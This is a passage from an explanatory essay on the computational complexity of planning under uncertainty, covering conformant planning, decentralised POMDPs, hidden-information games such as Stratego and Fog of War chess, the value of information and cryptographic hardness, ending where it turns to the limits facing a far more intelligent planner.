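The planner T0 performed best in the conformant track of the 2006 International Planning Competition. It found a plan to open a safe with 100 possible combinations in 2.5 seconds, while the planner Conformant-FF took 1,252 seconds. It also found a plan of 3,898 steps for a robot that starts in an unknown corner of a 120 × 120 grid. But it failed to solve even the smallest addition problem within two hours. It could also fail on problems with a width of 1. T0 solved coin-collecting problem 20 in 0.2 seconds but ran out of time on problem 21.

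Width measures how hard a problem is for this translation, but other methods may solve the same problem easily. T0 ran out of memory while trying to find a fixed series of comparisons that sorts ten items. KACMBP, a planner that searches belief states using compact logical representations, solved that problem in 0.1 seconds. Rewriting the problem can also help. When Palacios and Geffner described the sorting problem in terms of comparisons between pairs of items, their method could handle up to 20 items.

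### Tracking beliefs with sensors

Observations can connect facts that were previously independent. In Minesweeper, a square without a mine shows how many of its neighbours contain one, so learning about one neighbour affects what the player can conclude about the others. Because neighbourhoods overlap, every square can become relevant to every other, and the width grows with the size of the board.

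*Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (Bonet and Geffner, 2013) defines a measure called causal width, which counts only the uncertain variables that directly or indirectly cause a particular observation, goal or condition for an action. In Minesweeper, what the player sees on opening a square depends only on that square and its neighbours, at most nine squares in total. A board with 480 squares has up to 2^480, or about 3 × 10^144, arrangements of mines. If the planner keeps a separate belief for each square and its neighbours, it has to consider at most 512 arrangements per group, or about 246,000 in all.

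After each observation, the planner removes the arrangements that no longer fit, then compares overlapping groups to remove more. This takes time and memory exponential only in the causal width. The planner rules out only what is impossible, but it may miss conclusions that depend on many groups at once. Bonet and Geffner combined the method with simple rules for choosing actions and achieved state-of-the-art results in real time on Minesweeper, Battleship and the Wumpus world, a game about exploring a dangerous cave.

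### What success on benchmarks measures

These results show that many useful problems are far easier than the worst cases. They don't show how common such problems are, because researchers tend to choose benchmarks that at least one method can solve. For instance, 10 of the 15 conformant families have width 1, but this may reflect how people design test problems as much as planning in general.

The number of states is also a poor measure of difficulty. The 50-rock problem that VOPP solved has about 7 × 10^21 states, but the robots know where they are and each reading concerns a single rock. If the rocks' qualities are independent at the start, they stay independent, and the belief is just 50 probabilities. By contrast, the hard POMDP built from a formula with 100 clauses needs only a few tens of thousands of states.

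On the largest problems, nobody knows how good the best possible plan is. VOPP beat three other solvers on the map with a 94% success rate, but a perfect planner might succeed every time or only slightly more often than VOPP. On smaller problems, researchers can compare a solver's result with SARSOP's bounds to see how far it can be from the best.

Planners have also been tested on real robots, whose designers can't choose only convenient situations. Ye and colleagues used DESPOT to drive a golf cart among pedestrians. The cart's sensors can't detect where each pedestrian intends to go, so the planner has to infer it from their movements while choosing the cart's next action in real time. DESPOT was also a core part of the mine-detecting robot that won the 2015 Humanitarian Robotics and Automation Technology Challenge, where the organisers set the task.

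## What changes when other players also have hidden information?

Ye and colleagues' golf cart couldn't observe where pedestrians intended to go, but the pedestrians weren't trying to mislead it, so its planner could treat their intentions as random. An opponent reacts to the planner, conceals its own moves and may try to create a false belief. In the depot problem with eight sites, one visit and no sensor, going to site 3 succeeds with probability 0.125 if the depot was placed at random. But if an opponent placed it knowing that the planner always goes to site 3, the planner never finds it. Picking a site at random restores the probability to 0.125, wherever the opponent puts the depot.

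A planner that remembers its whole history never gains by randomising when the only uncertainty comes from chance events with known probabilities. A random plan does only as well as the average of the fixed plans it mixes, so at least one of those plans does at least as well.

### A threat that may be a bluff

Suppose an enemy force at a river crossing is strong or weak with equal probability, and only the enemy knows which. The enemy can withdraw, which is worth 1 to the planner, or threaten to attack. If the planner yields to a threat, it loses 1. If it fights, it loses 2 against a strong force and gains 2 against a weak one. The enemy loses whatever the planner gains.

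A strong enemy should always threaten. The interesting choice is how often a weak one should:

- If a weak enemy never threatens, every threat is genuine. The planner yields to all of them and breaks even on average.
- If a weak enemy always threatens, the planner fights every time and again breaks even.
- If a weak enemy threatens a third of the time, the planner loses 1/3 on average, whether it fights or yields.

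The enemy therefore does best by bluffing unpredictably, and the planner has to be unpredictable too. If the planner always yields, a weak enemy will always threaten, and the planner loses 1 every time. If it always fights, weak enemies stop bluffing, and the planner loses 1/2 on average. By fighting two thirds of the time, it limits its average loss to 1/3, whatever the enemy does.

These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. When one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a player at least the equilibrium's average result, even against an opponent who knows the strategy but can't predict its random choices.

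The example also shows why beliefs are harder to track. With these strategies, a threat raises the probability of a strong force from 1/2 to 3/4. To calculate this with Bayes' rule, the planner needs to know how often a weak enemy threatens. That probability would be part of the model in a POMDP, but here the enemy chooses it. The enemy's best choice depends on how often it expects the planner to fight, which depends on what the planner expects of the enemy. If the enemy's strategy were fixed and known, the planner would face an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state included everything the enemy knew.

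### When can a player force a win?

John Reif (1984), in *The Complexity of Two-Player Games of Incomplete Information*, studied the goal of winning for certain, which is stricter than achieving a good average result. The games have compactly described positions and no limit on the number of moves. One example uses a box of perforated sliding plates. The players take turns sliding a plate in or out, and a player wins by opening a line of holes through the whole box. Screens hide some of each player's plates from the other.

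Deciding whether a player can force a win in such games is 2-EXP-complete. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete in what Reif called blindfold games, where the opponent's moves never change anything the player can see, and EXP-complete if both players see everything. Rintanen found the same three classes for planning with uncertain effects under partial, no and full observation, respectively. The classes match because a plan that must work under every possible effect must also work if an opponent chooses the effects.

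Whether a player can force a win does not depend on how much the opponent can see. A winning strategy has to beat every sequence of moves, including one that an ignorant opponent would find only by luck. Bluffing therefore cannot help, because it works only if the opponent might guess wrong.

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their pieces can move to, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king. Stannat (2026), in *Fog of War Chess*, proved that White can always force a win with a king and queen against a lone king if White knows where the black king starts, even though White may not see its later moves.

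White brings the king to a corner, say A1, with the queen beside it on A2. The queen then moves to B2, the king to B1, the queen to C2, and so on across the board. If the black king is on the second rank, the queen captures it. If it is on the first, the queen finds it and eventually traps it against the edge. If the black king captures the queen, the white king recaptures and wins. Once the queen reaches H2, the black king must be on one of the 48 squares in the other six ranks. Further sweeps restrict it to three ranks and then two. Each sweep shrinks the set of possible states, as moving left along the corridor did for the blind robot.

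In ordinary chess, a king and rook can always beat a lone king. Stannat found starting positions in Fog of War chess from which a king and rook can't guarantee a win, although a king and two rooks can. No single-rook strategy from those positions works against every possible series of black moves, but this doesn't mean that a single rook usually fails.

### Teams that cannot talk

Gary Peterson and Reif showed in *Multiple-Person Alternation* (1979) that the problem becomes undecidable when two teammates with separate information play against an opponent. No algorithm can always determine whether the team can force a win, even if the game has finitely many positions.

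A simplified version of the argument has two teammates try to convince a referee that a certain computer program stops. Each has to recite the program's whole run, one symbol at a time, giving the full contents of its memory after every step. The opponent decides who recites next, and each teammate hears only the requests addressed to it. The referee can remember only a few symbols, but that is enough for two tests:

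1. The opponent asks the teammates for symbols in turn from the beginning. Their recitals must be identical.
2. The opponent lets one teammate get a full step ahead before it starts to alternate. What that teammate recites must then follow from what the other recites, according to the program's rules.

Neither teammate knows which test is under way, so their recitals have to pass both. Only a true run that ends passes both, so the team can force a win exactly when the program stops. A single player who gave both recitals would know which test was under way. In the second test, that player could let the recitals contradict each other wherever the referee was not comparing them, and so fake a run that ends.

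Whether a single planner can guarantee success is decidable because there are only finitely many sets of possible states. A team must also consider what each member thinks the other knows, what each thinks the other thinks it knows, and so on, and no finite list covers all these cases. Peterson, Reif and Salman Azhar later showed that the problem becomes decidable again if the players can be ranked so that each knows everything the next one knows. Each extra rank can make the running time exponentially longer.

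### Two agents on the same side

With a time limit, the team's problem is decidable but still very hard, even without an opponent. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) studied a model they call a decentralised POMDP, in which agents share a single reward but have separate observations. Examples include robots in a soccer team and controllers in different parts of a power grid. Each agent follows its own policy, choosing actions based on its own observations, while the rewards and the next state depend on every agent's actions.

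Finding the best joint policy for two or more agents is NEXP-complete, for flat descriptions and horizons shorter than the number of states. The same problem for a single planner is PSPACE-complete, so it might still have a polynomial algorithm. The multi-agent problem has none, because NEXP contains EXP, which is strictly larger than P. If NEXP is also larger than EXP, as most theorists expect, even exponential time is not always enough.

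The problem is in NEXP because an algorithm can guess a joint policy of exponential length and calculate its expected reward in exponential time. To show that it is NEXP-hard, Bernstein and colleagues start from a tiling puzzle. The puzzle consists of a square board, a few types of tile, and rules about which tiles may be next to each other. The task is to decide whether tiles can fill the board without breaking a rule. The description gives the board's side length in binary, so 21 digits are enough to describe a board with sides of 2^20 squares, or about 10^12 squares in all.

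In the planning problem, two squares are chosen at random, and each agent is told one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its square. If both have the same square, they must name the same tile, and if their squares are neighbours, the two tiles must be allowed next to each other. Otherwise they receive a penalty. The agents are sure to avoid the penalty exactly when they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole board.

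The agents must be separated because, as Allen (2015) notes in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, an agent who knew both squares could fake a tiling that does not exist. Suppose each row has four squares and there are tiles numbered 0, 1 and 2. The first tile must be 0, only 1 may follow 0, only 2 may follow 1, and nothing may follow 2, so the fourth square cannot be filled. An agent that saw both squares could still pass every test within a row by answering 0 and 0 when they are the same and 0 and 1 when they are neighbours. Two agents who each see one square have to commit to a tile for every square, so they fail the test on some pair of squares.

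The process can't store the two squares, because a state for every pair of locations would make the problem exponentially large. It therefore reveals each location one binary digit at a time and stores only one digit from each. After naming their tiles, the agents must repeat their locations digit by digit, and the process uses these repetitions to check whether the squares are equal or adjacent. An agent that lies about its location risks a penalty, because it doesn't know which digit the process stored. The stored digit plays the same role as the hidden variable in Lusena and colleagues' proof and the watched cell in Rintanen's.

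The large board has 2^80 pairs of squares, so a flawed pair of policies may incur a penalty only about once in 10^24 attempts. As with the 1987 result for POMDPs, the question is whether only perfect plans are this hard to find. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, showed that finding a joint policy within a given error of the best is also NEXP-complete.

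A single planner can plan each branch separately, because the best continuation depends only on its current belief. With two agents, the first agent's best action depends on what the second would do after each history the second may have seen. The second agent's best actions depend in turn on the first agent's whole policy, so an algorithm can't, in general, plan one branch without considering the others.

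### What communication changes

If the agents can share every observation instantly and without penalty, they can act as a single agent that receives all their observations, and the problem is an ordinary POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues use the term decentralised MDP for the case where the agents' observations together reveal the exact state. This case becomes an ordinary MDP, which is in P, if the agents can share observations in this way, but it is still NEXP-complete if they cannot communicate.

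Delays and limits on communication can make planning much harder. An algorithm from 1982 is efficient if the agents share what they know at every step, even if each message takes a step to arrive. Another, from 1996, works when they share information only once every K steps, but the number of states it has to consider grows doubly exponentially with K. Messages that are limited or carry a penalty don't need a new model, because sending a message is an action and receiving one is an observation. The agents then also have to plan what to say and when.

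Planning is easier for teams whose members hardly affect one another. Allen reports a result by Becker and colleagues (2004) that the planning problem is only NP-complete if the agents share a reward and may affect what the others observe, but otherwise act independently.

### Competing teams

When the agents no longer share a single reward, the model is called a partially observable stochastic game. Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk (2008) considered two teams with at least two members each and asked whether the first team has policies that give every member a positive expected reward, whatever the other team does. According to Allen, they proved that this problem is complete for NEXP^NP. An algorithm for a problem in this class may guess an exponentially long answer and use a solver for NP problems to check it. Here it guesses the first team's joint policy and checks that the other team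 has no reply that defeats it.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk's requirement is strict, because it must hold even against opponents who would harm themselves to hurt the first team. Allen instead asks for policies that give the first team a positive expected reward whenever the second team gets one. This problem is complete for the same class for teams of any size, including one. Goldsmith and Mundhenk's question is open for one-member teams, because a single member would learn all the squares in the tiling test and could cheat.

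Both results concern policies that always choose the same action after the same history, so they do not cover the random strategies that the river example requires.

### Fog of War chess

Programs now play several large games with hidden information better than the best humans. In Fog of War chess, the number of positions that fit what a player has seen is often a million and can reach a billion, according to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025). This number can rise from hundreds to millions and fall back to hundreds within a few moves.

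Earlier game programs often needed a much larger set of positions. They started with the positions a player considered possible, added every position the opponent might consider possible in any of those, and repeated this until nothing new appeared. In two-player Texas hold'em poker this set has at most about 1.6 million members, but in Fog of War chess it can have 10^18. Zhang and Sandholm give an example of two chess positions that look unrelated but are connected by nine levels of "I think that you think".

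Their program, Obscuro, avoids building this set. On each turn it does the following:

1. It lists all positions that fit its observations, and draws a random sample of up to a few hundred.
2. It builds a game tree from the sample and its earlier calculations. It leaves out any position that it knows the opponent knows it has ruled out.
3. It computes an approximate equilibrium for this tree, extends the tree where play is likely to go, and repeats both steps until its time runs out. Stockfish, an ordinary chess program, evaluates the positions at the ends of the tree as if both players could see everything.
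4. It picks a move at random from at most three of the most probable ones, or plays the most probable one if randomising looks unsafe.

The shortcut in the second step has no general guarantee, because a position that Obscuro leaves out may still affect the best move. Obscuro also randomises its moves less than it would if it followed its calculated probabilities exactly. In a 1,000-game match against a version without this limit, the normal version scored 70.2%, counting each draw as half a win. This is probably because the calculated probabilities are approximate, so some of the moves given a low probability are mistakes.

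Doubling Obscuro's thinking time helps less as the time per move grows. With 1/8 of a second per move, it scored 56.4% against itself with 1/16 of a second, but with 16 seconds it scored only 52.3% against itself with eight seconds.

Zhang and Sandholm also note that even a perfect player, meaning one with the best guaranteed average result, should sometimes lose to an opponent who moves at random. In some openings, for instance, Obscuro occasionally leaves itself open to an early queen check. Whether a player can force a win, which is the question Reif studied, is a poor measure of how strong that player is.

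### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece meets an enemy piece. According to Popular Science's *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*, there are more than 10^66 possible deployments. That figure counts both sides, so at the start each player faces about 1.4 × 10^33 possible arrangements of the enemy's pieces, far too many for Obscuro's method of listing every possible position.

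DeepMind's 2022 program DeepNash learned by playing against itself and did not search ahead during a game. According to *Stratego Master*, its training included a reference version of its strategy, which its developers repeatedly replaced with the latest version until the strategy stopped changing. Google DeepMind (2022) says this brings its play towards a Nash equilibrium, which makes it very hard to exploit. *Stratego Master* also reports that DeepNash learned to deceive opponents by moving weak pieces as if they were strong, and vice versa. It reached third place in the rankings of Gravon, an online games site, but was not better than the best humans.

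*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a superhuman Stratego program trained for a few thousand dollars. The program uses two neural networks. One chooses moves and learned from 163 million games against itself. The other, a belief model, estimates the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved. Before each move, Ataraxos draws plausible arrangements of those pieces from the belief model, plays out its candidate moves in each, and uses the results to choose. This resembles how POMCP samples states, except that the probabilities come from learned patterns of play instead of a given model.

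According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), DeepNash trained for two to three months on 1,024 specialised chips, at an estimated cost of $3 million to $4.5 million. Ataraxos needed 16 graphics processors for a week and four more for four days, and played about 34 times fewer training games. Slashdot's *DeepMind AI Topples Experts at Complex Game Stratego* reports that Karl Tuyls, who worked on DeepNash, had taken its success as evidence that Stratego does not require search. Ataraxos plays better with search, but its training method also differed from DeepNash's, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from search.

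### Generals.io

A program from 2026 reached the top of another game, Generals.io, without search. Players expand their territory on a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells and try to capture the opponent's base, called the general. They move at the same time, every half second, and see only their own cells and the ones next to them. A public scoreboard shows each side's total land and army.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against its current self and was rewarded only for winning or losing. Because a network that plays at random almost never finds a distant general, training began with the two generals two to six cells apart and gradually increased the distance. In matches, the program uses the average of the network's parameters over roughly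 the last thousand rounds of training. This averaged version beat the latest one at every checkpoint after the early stages, possibly because it can still handle opponents that the latest version no longer plays against.

The network receives the history of the opponent's scoreboard totals, from which it can infer what is happening in the fog. One part of the network also seems to track the enemy general's location. Straka and colleagues divided the board into 64 patches and checked which patch this part weighted most. After the two sides had met but before the general was visible, that patch contained the general 32% of the time and was within one patch of the correct one 79% of the time. Random guessing would give 1.6% and 12%. The researchers caution that this does not show that the network uses the information to choose its moves.

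The program ranked first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. The table lists its results under one of its account names, Average Joe, alongside those of the other three programs. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* records the match against Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) gives the result at the 2025 world championship.

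| Program | Game | Opponents | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscuro | Fog of War chess | Best earlier program | 1,000 | 834 wins, 33 draws, 133 losses |
| Obscuro | Fog of War chess | Humans rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97 wins, 3 losses |
| Obscuro | Fog of War chess | Top-ranked human | 20 | 16 wins, 4 losses |
| DeepNash | Stratego | Other programs | 800 | 97.1% wins |
| DeepNash | Stratego | Human experts on Gravon | 50 | 84% wins |
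| Ataraxos | Stratego | Pim Niemeijer | 20 | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | Challengers at the 2025 world championship | 40 | 38 wins |
| Average Joe | Generals.io | All rated opponents | 1,147 | 946 wins, 201 losses |
| Average Joe | Generals.io | Mithraaaa, widely considered the best human | 256 | 189 wins, 67 losses |
| Average Joe | Generals.io | shimatetsu, another top human | 50 | 32 wins, 18 losses |

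### Beating humans without solving the game

None of these programs has solved its game. To solve Stratego, a program would have to find a strategy that guarantees the best possible average result against every opponent, and nobody knows how close Ataraxos is to that. A match measures only whether one player handles hidden information better than another, and a human opponent also has to deal with hidden information but calculates far less. The programs' success is consistent with the worst-case theorems because each of these games has a board of limited size.

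A strategy can beat strong players and still have a weakness that a well-prepared opponent could exploit. The match against Niemeijer partly tested this. Ataraxos did not adapt between games, and Niemeijer knew it, so he could look for a flaw and exploit it repeatedly over the three weeks. He won once in 20 games. An opponent with a copy of the program and plenty of computing power would be a harder test.

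Speed may also explain part of the programs' advantage over humans in some games. Generals.io gives human players half a second per turn, and Obscuro's human opponents started each game with three minutes and gained two seconds per move. The results do not show how the same people would play with hours to think.

All these programs also had a correct model of their game. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games in their simulator, and it matched the real game on every cell at every turn. Exact rules make it possible to learn from 163 million practice games, because what a program learns in practice also applies in a real match. They also limit what a player can be unsure about. A Stratego player doesn't know where the enemy's marshal is, but knows that there is exactly one and what it can do. A military commander may not know how many units the enemy has, what its weapons can do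 or what it is trying to achieve, and has no simulator that reproduces past wars move for move.

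## Is the limit one of information or of computation?

A planner may do worse than one that sees the whole situation because its observations leave it unsure which action is best, or because it fails to work out the best way to use them. The information shortfall is the difference between the best possible result with full sight and the best possible result with the available observations. The computation shortfall is the difference between the best possible result with those observations and the result of the policy the planner finds. A wrong model of the world adds a third shortfall, because the best policy for the model may do badly in reality.

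In the depot problem with eight sites and one visit, a planner that can see the depot always finds it. With one reading from the 0.65 sensor, the best policy is to send the patrol to the site the sensor indicates, which succeeds with probability 0.65. Without a reading, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.125. More computation cannot improve these figures, because the policies are already optimal. A sensor that was right 90% of the time would reduce the chance of missing the depot from 35% to 10%.

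A planner that took the reading but sent the patrol to site 1 regardless would succeed with probability 0.125. Its total loss of 0.875 would consist of an information shortfall of 0.35 and a computation shortfall of 0.525.

### What information is worth

Let V_blind, V_partial and V_full be the best expected rewards with no observations, some observations and full sight, in problems that are otherwise the same. Then

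V_blind ≤ V_partial ≤ V_full

A planner with sensors can carry out any blind plan by ignoring them, so its best result is at least as good as a blind planner's. Similarly, a planner that sees the state can do at least as well as one with sensors, because it can simulate them. At each step, it draws a random observation with the probabilities the sensor would have in that state, then takes the action the other planner's policy prescribes. These comparisons assume that nobody else behaves differently because the planner has a sensor.

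The value of information is the best expected reward with the information minus the best expected reward without it. In the depot problem, one reading is worth 0.525 to a blind planner. Seeing the depot is worth 0.875 to a blind planner, but only 0.35 to one that already has a reading.

A second reading alone leaves the average chance of success at 0.65, because it can never make another site more likely than the one the first reading indicated. The two readings agree 44% of the time, and the chance of success is then 0.96. Otherwise two sites are tied and the chance is 0.41. A third reading can break the tie, and with three readings the best policy succeeds with probability 0.79.

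If each reading carried a small penalty, a planner that looked only one reading ahead would stop after the first and miss this gain. The loss would come from too little computation, even though it would look like a lack of information. The best policy already includes the best way to gather information with the available actions.

### Telling the two shortfalls apart

For a flat description, an algorithm can compute V_full quickly, because the problem is an MDP when the state is fully observable. Computing V_partial is much harder. If a planner does worse than V_full, its designer may therefore be unable to tell whether it needs better sensors or a better plan.

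In the blind planning problem with a hidden clause, a planner that could see which clause was chosen could always satisfy it. Suppose a blind planner finds an assignment that satisfies 99 of 100 clauses, so it succeeds with probability 0.99. The missing 0.01 is due entirely to limited computation if another assignment satisfies all 100 clauses, and entirely to missing information if none does. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete.

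The result with full observability still limits the combined size of the two shortfalls. VOPP's robot succeeds 94% of the time, so better sensors and better planning together could add at most about six percentage points.

### Proved limits and assumed ones

The complexity theorems concern only the limit on computation. They take the sensors as given and describe the time or memory needed to find the best policy with those sensors. They apply to every algorithm, whether a person, an organisation or a machine carries it out. A thousand analysts who divide the work perfectly are at most a thousand times as fast as one. Any of them might guess a good plan for a particular problem, but no general method can do better than the bounds allow.

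Some of these bounds are proven, and others depend on conjectures. The proof that P and EXP differ uses a program D that takes the text of any program M as input. D runs M on M's own text for up to 2^n steps, where n is the length of the text, and gives the opposite answer. If M doesn't finish in time, D answers "no". D takes exponential time.

Suppose some polynomial-time program always gave the same answers as D. Adding comments to its text would make n larger without changing what the program does, and for large enough n it would finish within 2^n steps. D would then give the opposite answer on that text, contradicting the assumption. Similar arguments separate PSPACE from EXPSPACE and EXP from 2-EXP. This line of work goes back to a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. According to Computational Complexity's *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)* (2026), that paper first defined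 classes of problems by running time and gave the field its name.

| Planning problem | Complexity | Can it have a polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Best blind plan, flat description, short horizon | NP-complete | Only if P = NP |
| Best policy with partial observations, flat description, short horizon | PSPACE-complete | Only if P = PSPACE |
| Classical planning, compact description | PSPACE-complete | Only if P = PSPACE |
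| Reaching a goal with probability 1 in a POMDP, flat description | EXP-complete | No |
| Conformant planning, compact description | EXPSPACE-complete | No |
| Contingent planning, compact description | 2-EXP-complete | No |
| Reaching a goal with probability above a threshold, no time limit | Undecidable | No, nor a slower one |

As of early December 2026, nobody has proved that P differs from NP or from PSPACE. A proof that P differs from NP would also show that P differs from PSPACE, but someone might separate P from PSPACE first. Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog on 3 December that he expected no human or machine to prove P ≠ NP in his lifetime. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that Aaronson felt in late November that such a proof was not far off.

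In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It implies that computing the permanent, a certain sum of products of a matrix's entries, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, and a similar count determines how likely a compactly described blind plan is to succeed. But real computers can do more than add and multiply, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof gives no technique for separating ordinary complexity classes such as P and NP.

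### Quantum computers

An ordinary computer needs only polynomial memory to solve any problem that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes. Conformant and contingent planning with compact descriptions provably need more than polynomial memory, so no quantum algorithm solves them in polynomial time. Quantum computers cannot solve undecidable problems either, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, however slowly. It is not known whether quantum computers can solve PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time, but few theorists expect it.

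Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer find one good plan among N in about √N steps, even when the search has no structure to exploit. Searching 2^80 plans would take about 2^40, or 10^12, steps. This doubles the number of yes-or-no choices the search can handle in the same time, but the time still grows exponentially with the number of choices.

Planning can also become harder if the hidden state is a quantum system. Barry, Barry and Aaronson (2014) showed in *Quantum POMDPs* that finding the best policy for a short horizon stays in PSPACE. But it becomes undecidable whether a planner can reach its goal with probability 1, a question that is decidable for ordinary POMDPs. Quantum amplitudes can cancel, so whether an outcome is possible depends on their exact values.

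### What more computing power buys

The benefit of a faster computer depends on how quickly the running time grows. This table gives the largest whole number n that a computer can handle with a trillion steps, a thousand times as many, and a million times as many. The first column gives the exact number of steps assumed, with logarithms to base 2.

| Steps needed | 10^12 steps | 10^15 steps | 10^18 steps |
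|---|---|---|---|
| n^3 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| n^(log n) | 79 | 133 | 212 |
| 2^n | 39 | 49 | 59 |
| 2^(2^n) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If planning time grows as 2^n, where n is the number of variables, a thousandfold increase in computing power lets a planner handle about ten more variables in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. If it grows as 2^(2^n), going from n = 5 to n = 6 raises the number of steps from 2^32 to 2^64, a factor of about four billion. Going from 6 to 7 multiplies it again by about 1.8 × 10^19.

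Looking further ahead also takes a lot of computation. The depot problem has nine actions and eight observations, so a full search tree has 72 branches at each step. A thousand times as much computing power extends that search by less than two steps.

Estimating how well a given plan works takes much less computation than finding the best plan. When the estimate comes from random simulations, its error shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so running a thousand times as many makes the error about 32 times smaller. But once the estimates are accurate enough to rank the plans correctly, further accuracy doesn't improve the choice of plan.

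### Better algorithms

A better algorithm can help far more than a faster computer. The subset sum problem asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. For 80 numbers, there are 2^80, or about 1.2 × 10^24, subsets to try. A better method splits the numbers into two groups of 40, lists the 2^40 possible sums for each group, sorts both lists and looks for one sum from each that together equal the target. This takes on the order of 10^12 steps, roughly a trillion times fewer than trying every subset.

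Better algorithms might still solve PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time. For EXP-complete problems, they can reduce the exponent but can't make the running time polynomial.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that an assumed limit can fail. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT with 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output and no human input. The gain in growth rate was small, though. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's version as proportional to

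n × log log n / √(log n)

which grows only slightly more slowly than n. The algorithm also gives nothing new for subset sum or for finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, because translating these problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

In practice, programs for logical formulas use conflict-driven clause learning. The program assigns values to variables until it reaches a contradiction, then works out which choices caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. One learned clause can eliminate an enormous number of assignments. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new 3-SAT algorithm will beat this method in practice.

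Clause learning also has hard cases. A formula can state that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no two sharing a hole. A person can see by counting that this is impossible, but basic clause learning can't use that simple argument and takes time exponential in the number of pigeons.

Planning methods, such as the translation for conformant problems of small width, also depend on structure. Boutilier and colleagues describe how human analysts often simplify a model by hand, leaving out features they consider irrelevant. If only eight of 20 yes-or-no variables matter, leaving out the other 12 reduces the number of states from 1,048,576 to 256. Leaving out a variable that does matter also makes the computation easier, but it makes the model wrong.

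Running 100 specialised planners side by side takes at most about 100 times as long as the fastest of them would take alone, so the combination is quick on every problem that any one of them solves quickly. But the combination is itself an algorithm, so the theorems apply to it too. For an EXP-complete problem, any fixed set of correct planners leaves some instances on which all of them need more than polynomial time.

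### Hard on average, or hard on purpose

A problem can be hard in the worst case even if an algorithm is fast on all but one instance in a billion. A problem is hard on average if every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of instances drawn at random from a specified distribution. Whether a problem is hard on average can therefore depend on the distribution. Fortnow points out on the blog Computational Complexity that P could differ from NP even if solvers worked well on every problem that people care about.

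Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, because a code would be useless if only one key in a million were hard to break, even if its worst case were intractable. The person who makes the key also needs to know the solution. One way to make such a problem is to pick two large primes at random and multiply them, which a computer does almost instantly. Nobody has published a fast method for ordinary computers to recover the primes from a large enough product.

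The same trick can produce hard planning problems. Suppose someone multiplies two large primes and publishes the product. The actions of a blind plan can encode the digits of two numbers, and the plan can reach its goal only if neither number is 1 and their product is the published one. The person who chose the primes knows a plan that works, but everyone else has to factor the product to find one. Blind planning is NP-complete, so it can encode any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

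Encryption can also protect a secret in either of two ways. Suppose the planner has no sensor but intercepts a message that names the depot's site as a three-digit binary number. The sender has tossed a coin for each digit and flipped that digit if the coin came up heads. If only the sender and recipient know the results of the tosses, every site fits the intercepted message equally well. The planner still has a 0.125 chance of finding the depot, however much it computes.

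Suppose instead that the sender has encrypted a long message with a 128-bit key. Only one key is likely to turn it into readable text, so the message contains the information the planner needs. With unlimited computing power, the planner would almost certainly find the depot. But there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, keys, and a computer that tried 10^18 per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. If the planner knows no better method, its computation shortfall is almost 0.875.

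Nobody has proved that any practical encryption with short keys is secure. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not be enough, because it would concern only the worst case. Basu and Sabin reported on 28 November 2026 that AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption. Around the same time, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that it would take astonishing luck for all current methods to survive AI mathematicians without being weakened.

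Two days after that report, Anthropic released a quantum attack on problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two encryption and signature standards designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. KIberblick's *KI und Kryptografie* (2026) explains that the attack exploits extra algebraic structure in the lattices, which also makes the standards efficient. The attack does not break either standard. Martin (2026) adds in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three companion papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

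*AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that unreleased models had found other cryptographic weaknesses. The companies said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but did not say which algorithms they affect or whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

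## Would these limits hold back a far more intelligent planner in a conflict?

Some writers have used complexity theory, or something close to it, to argue that no intelligence, however great, could see through the fog of war. As premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

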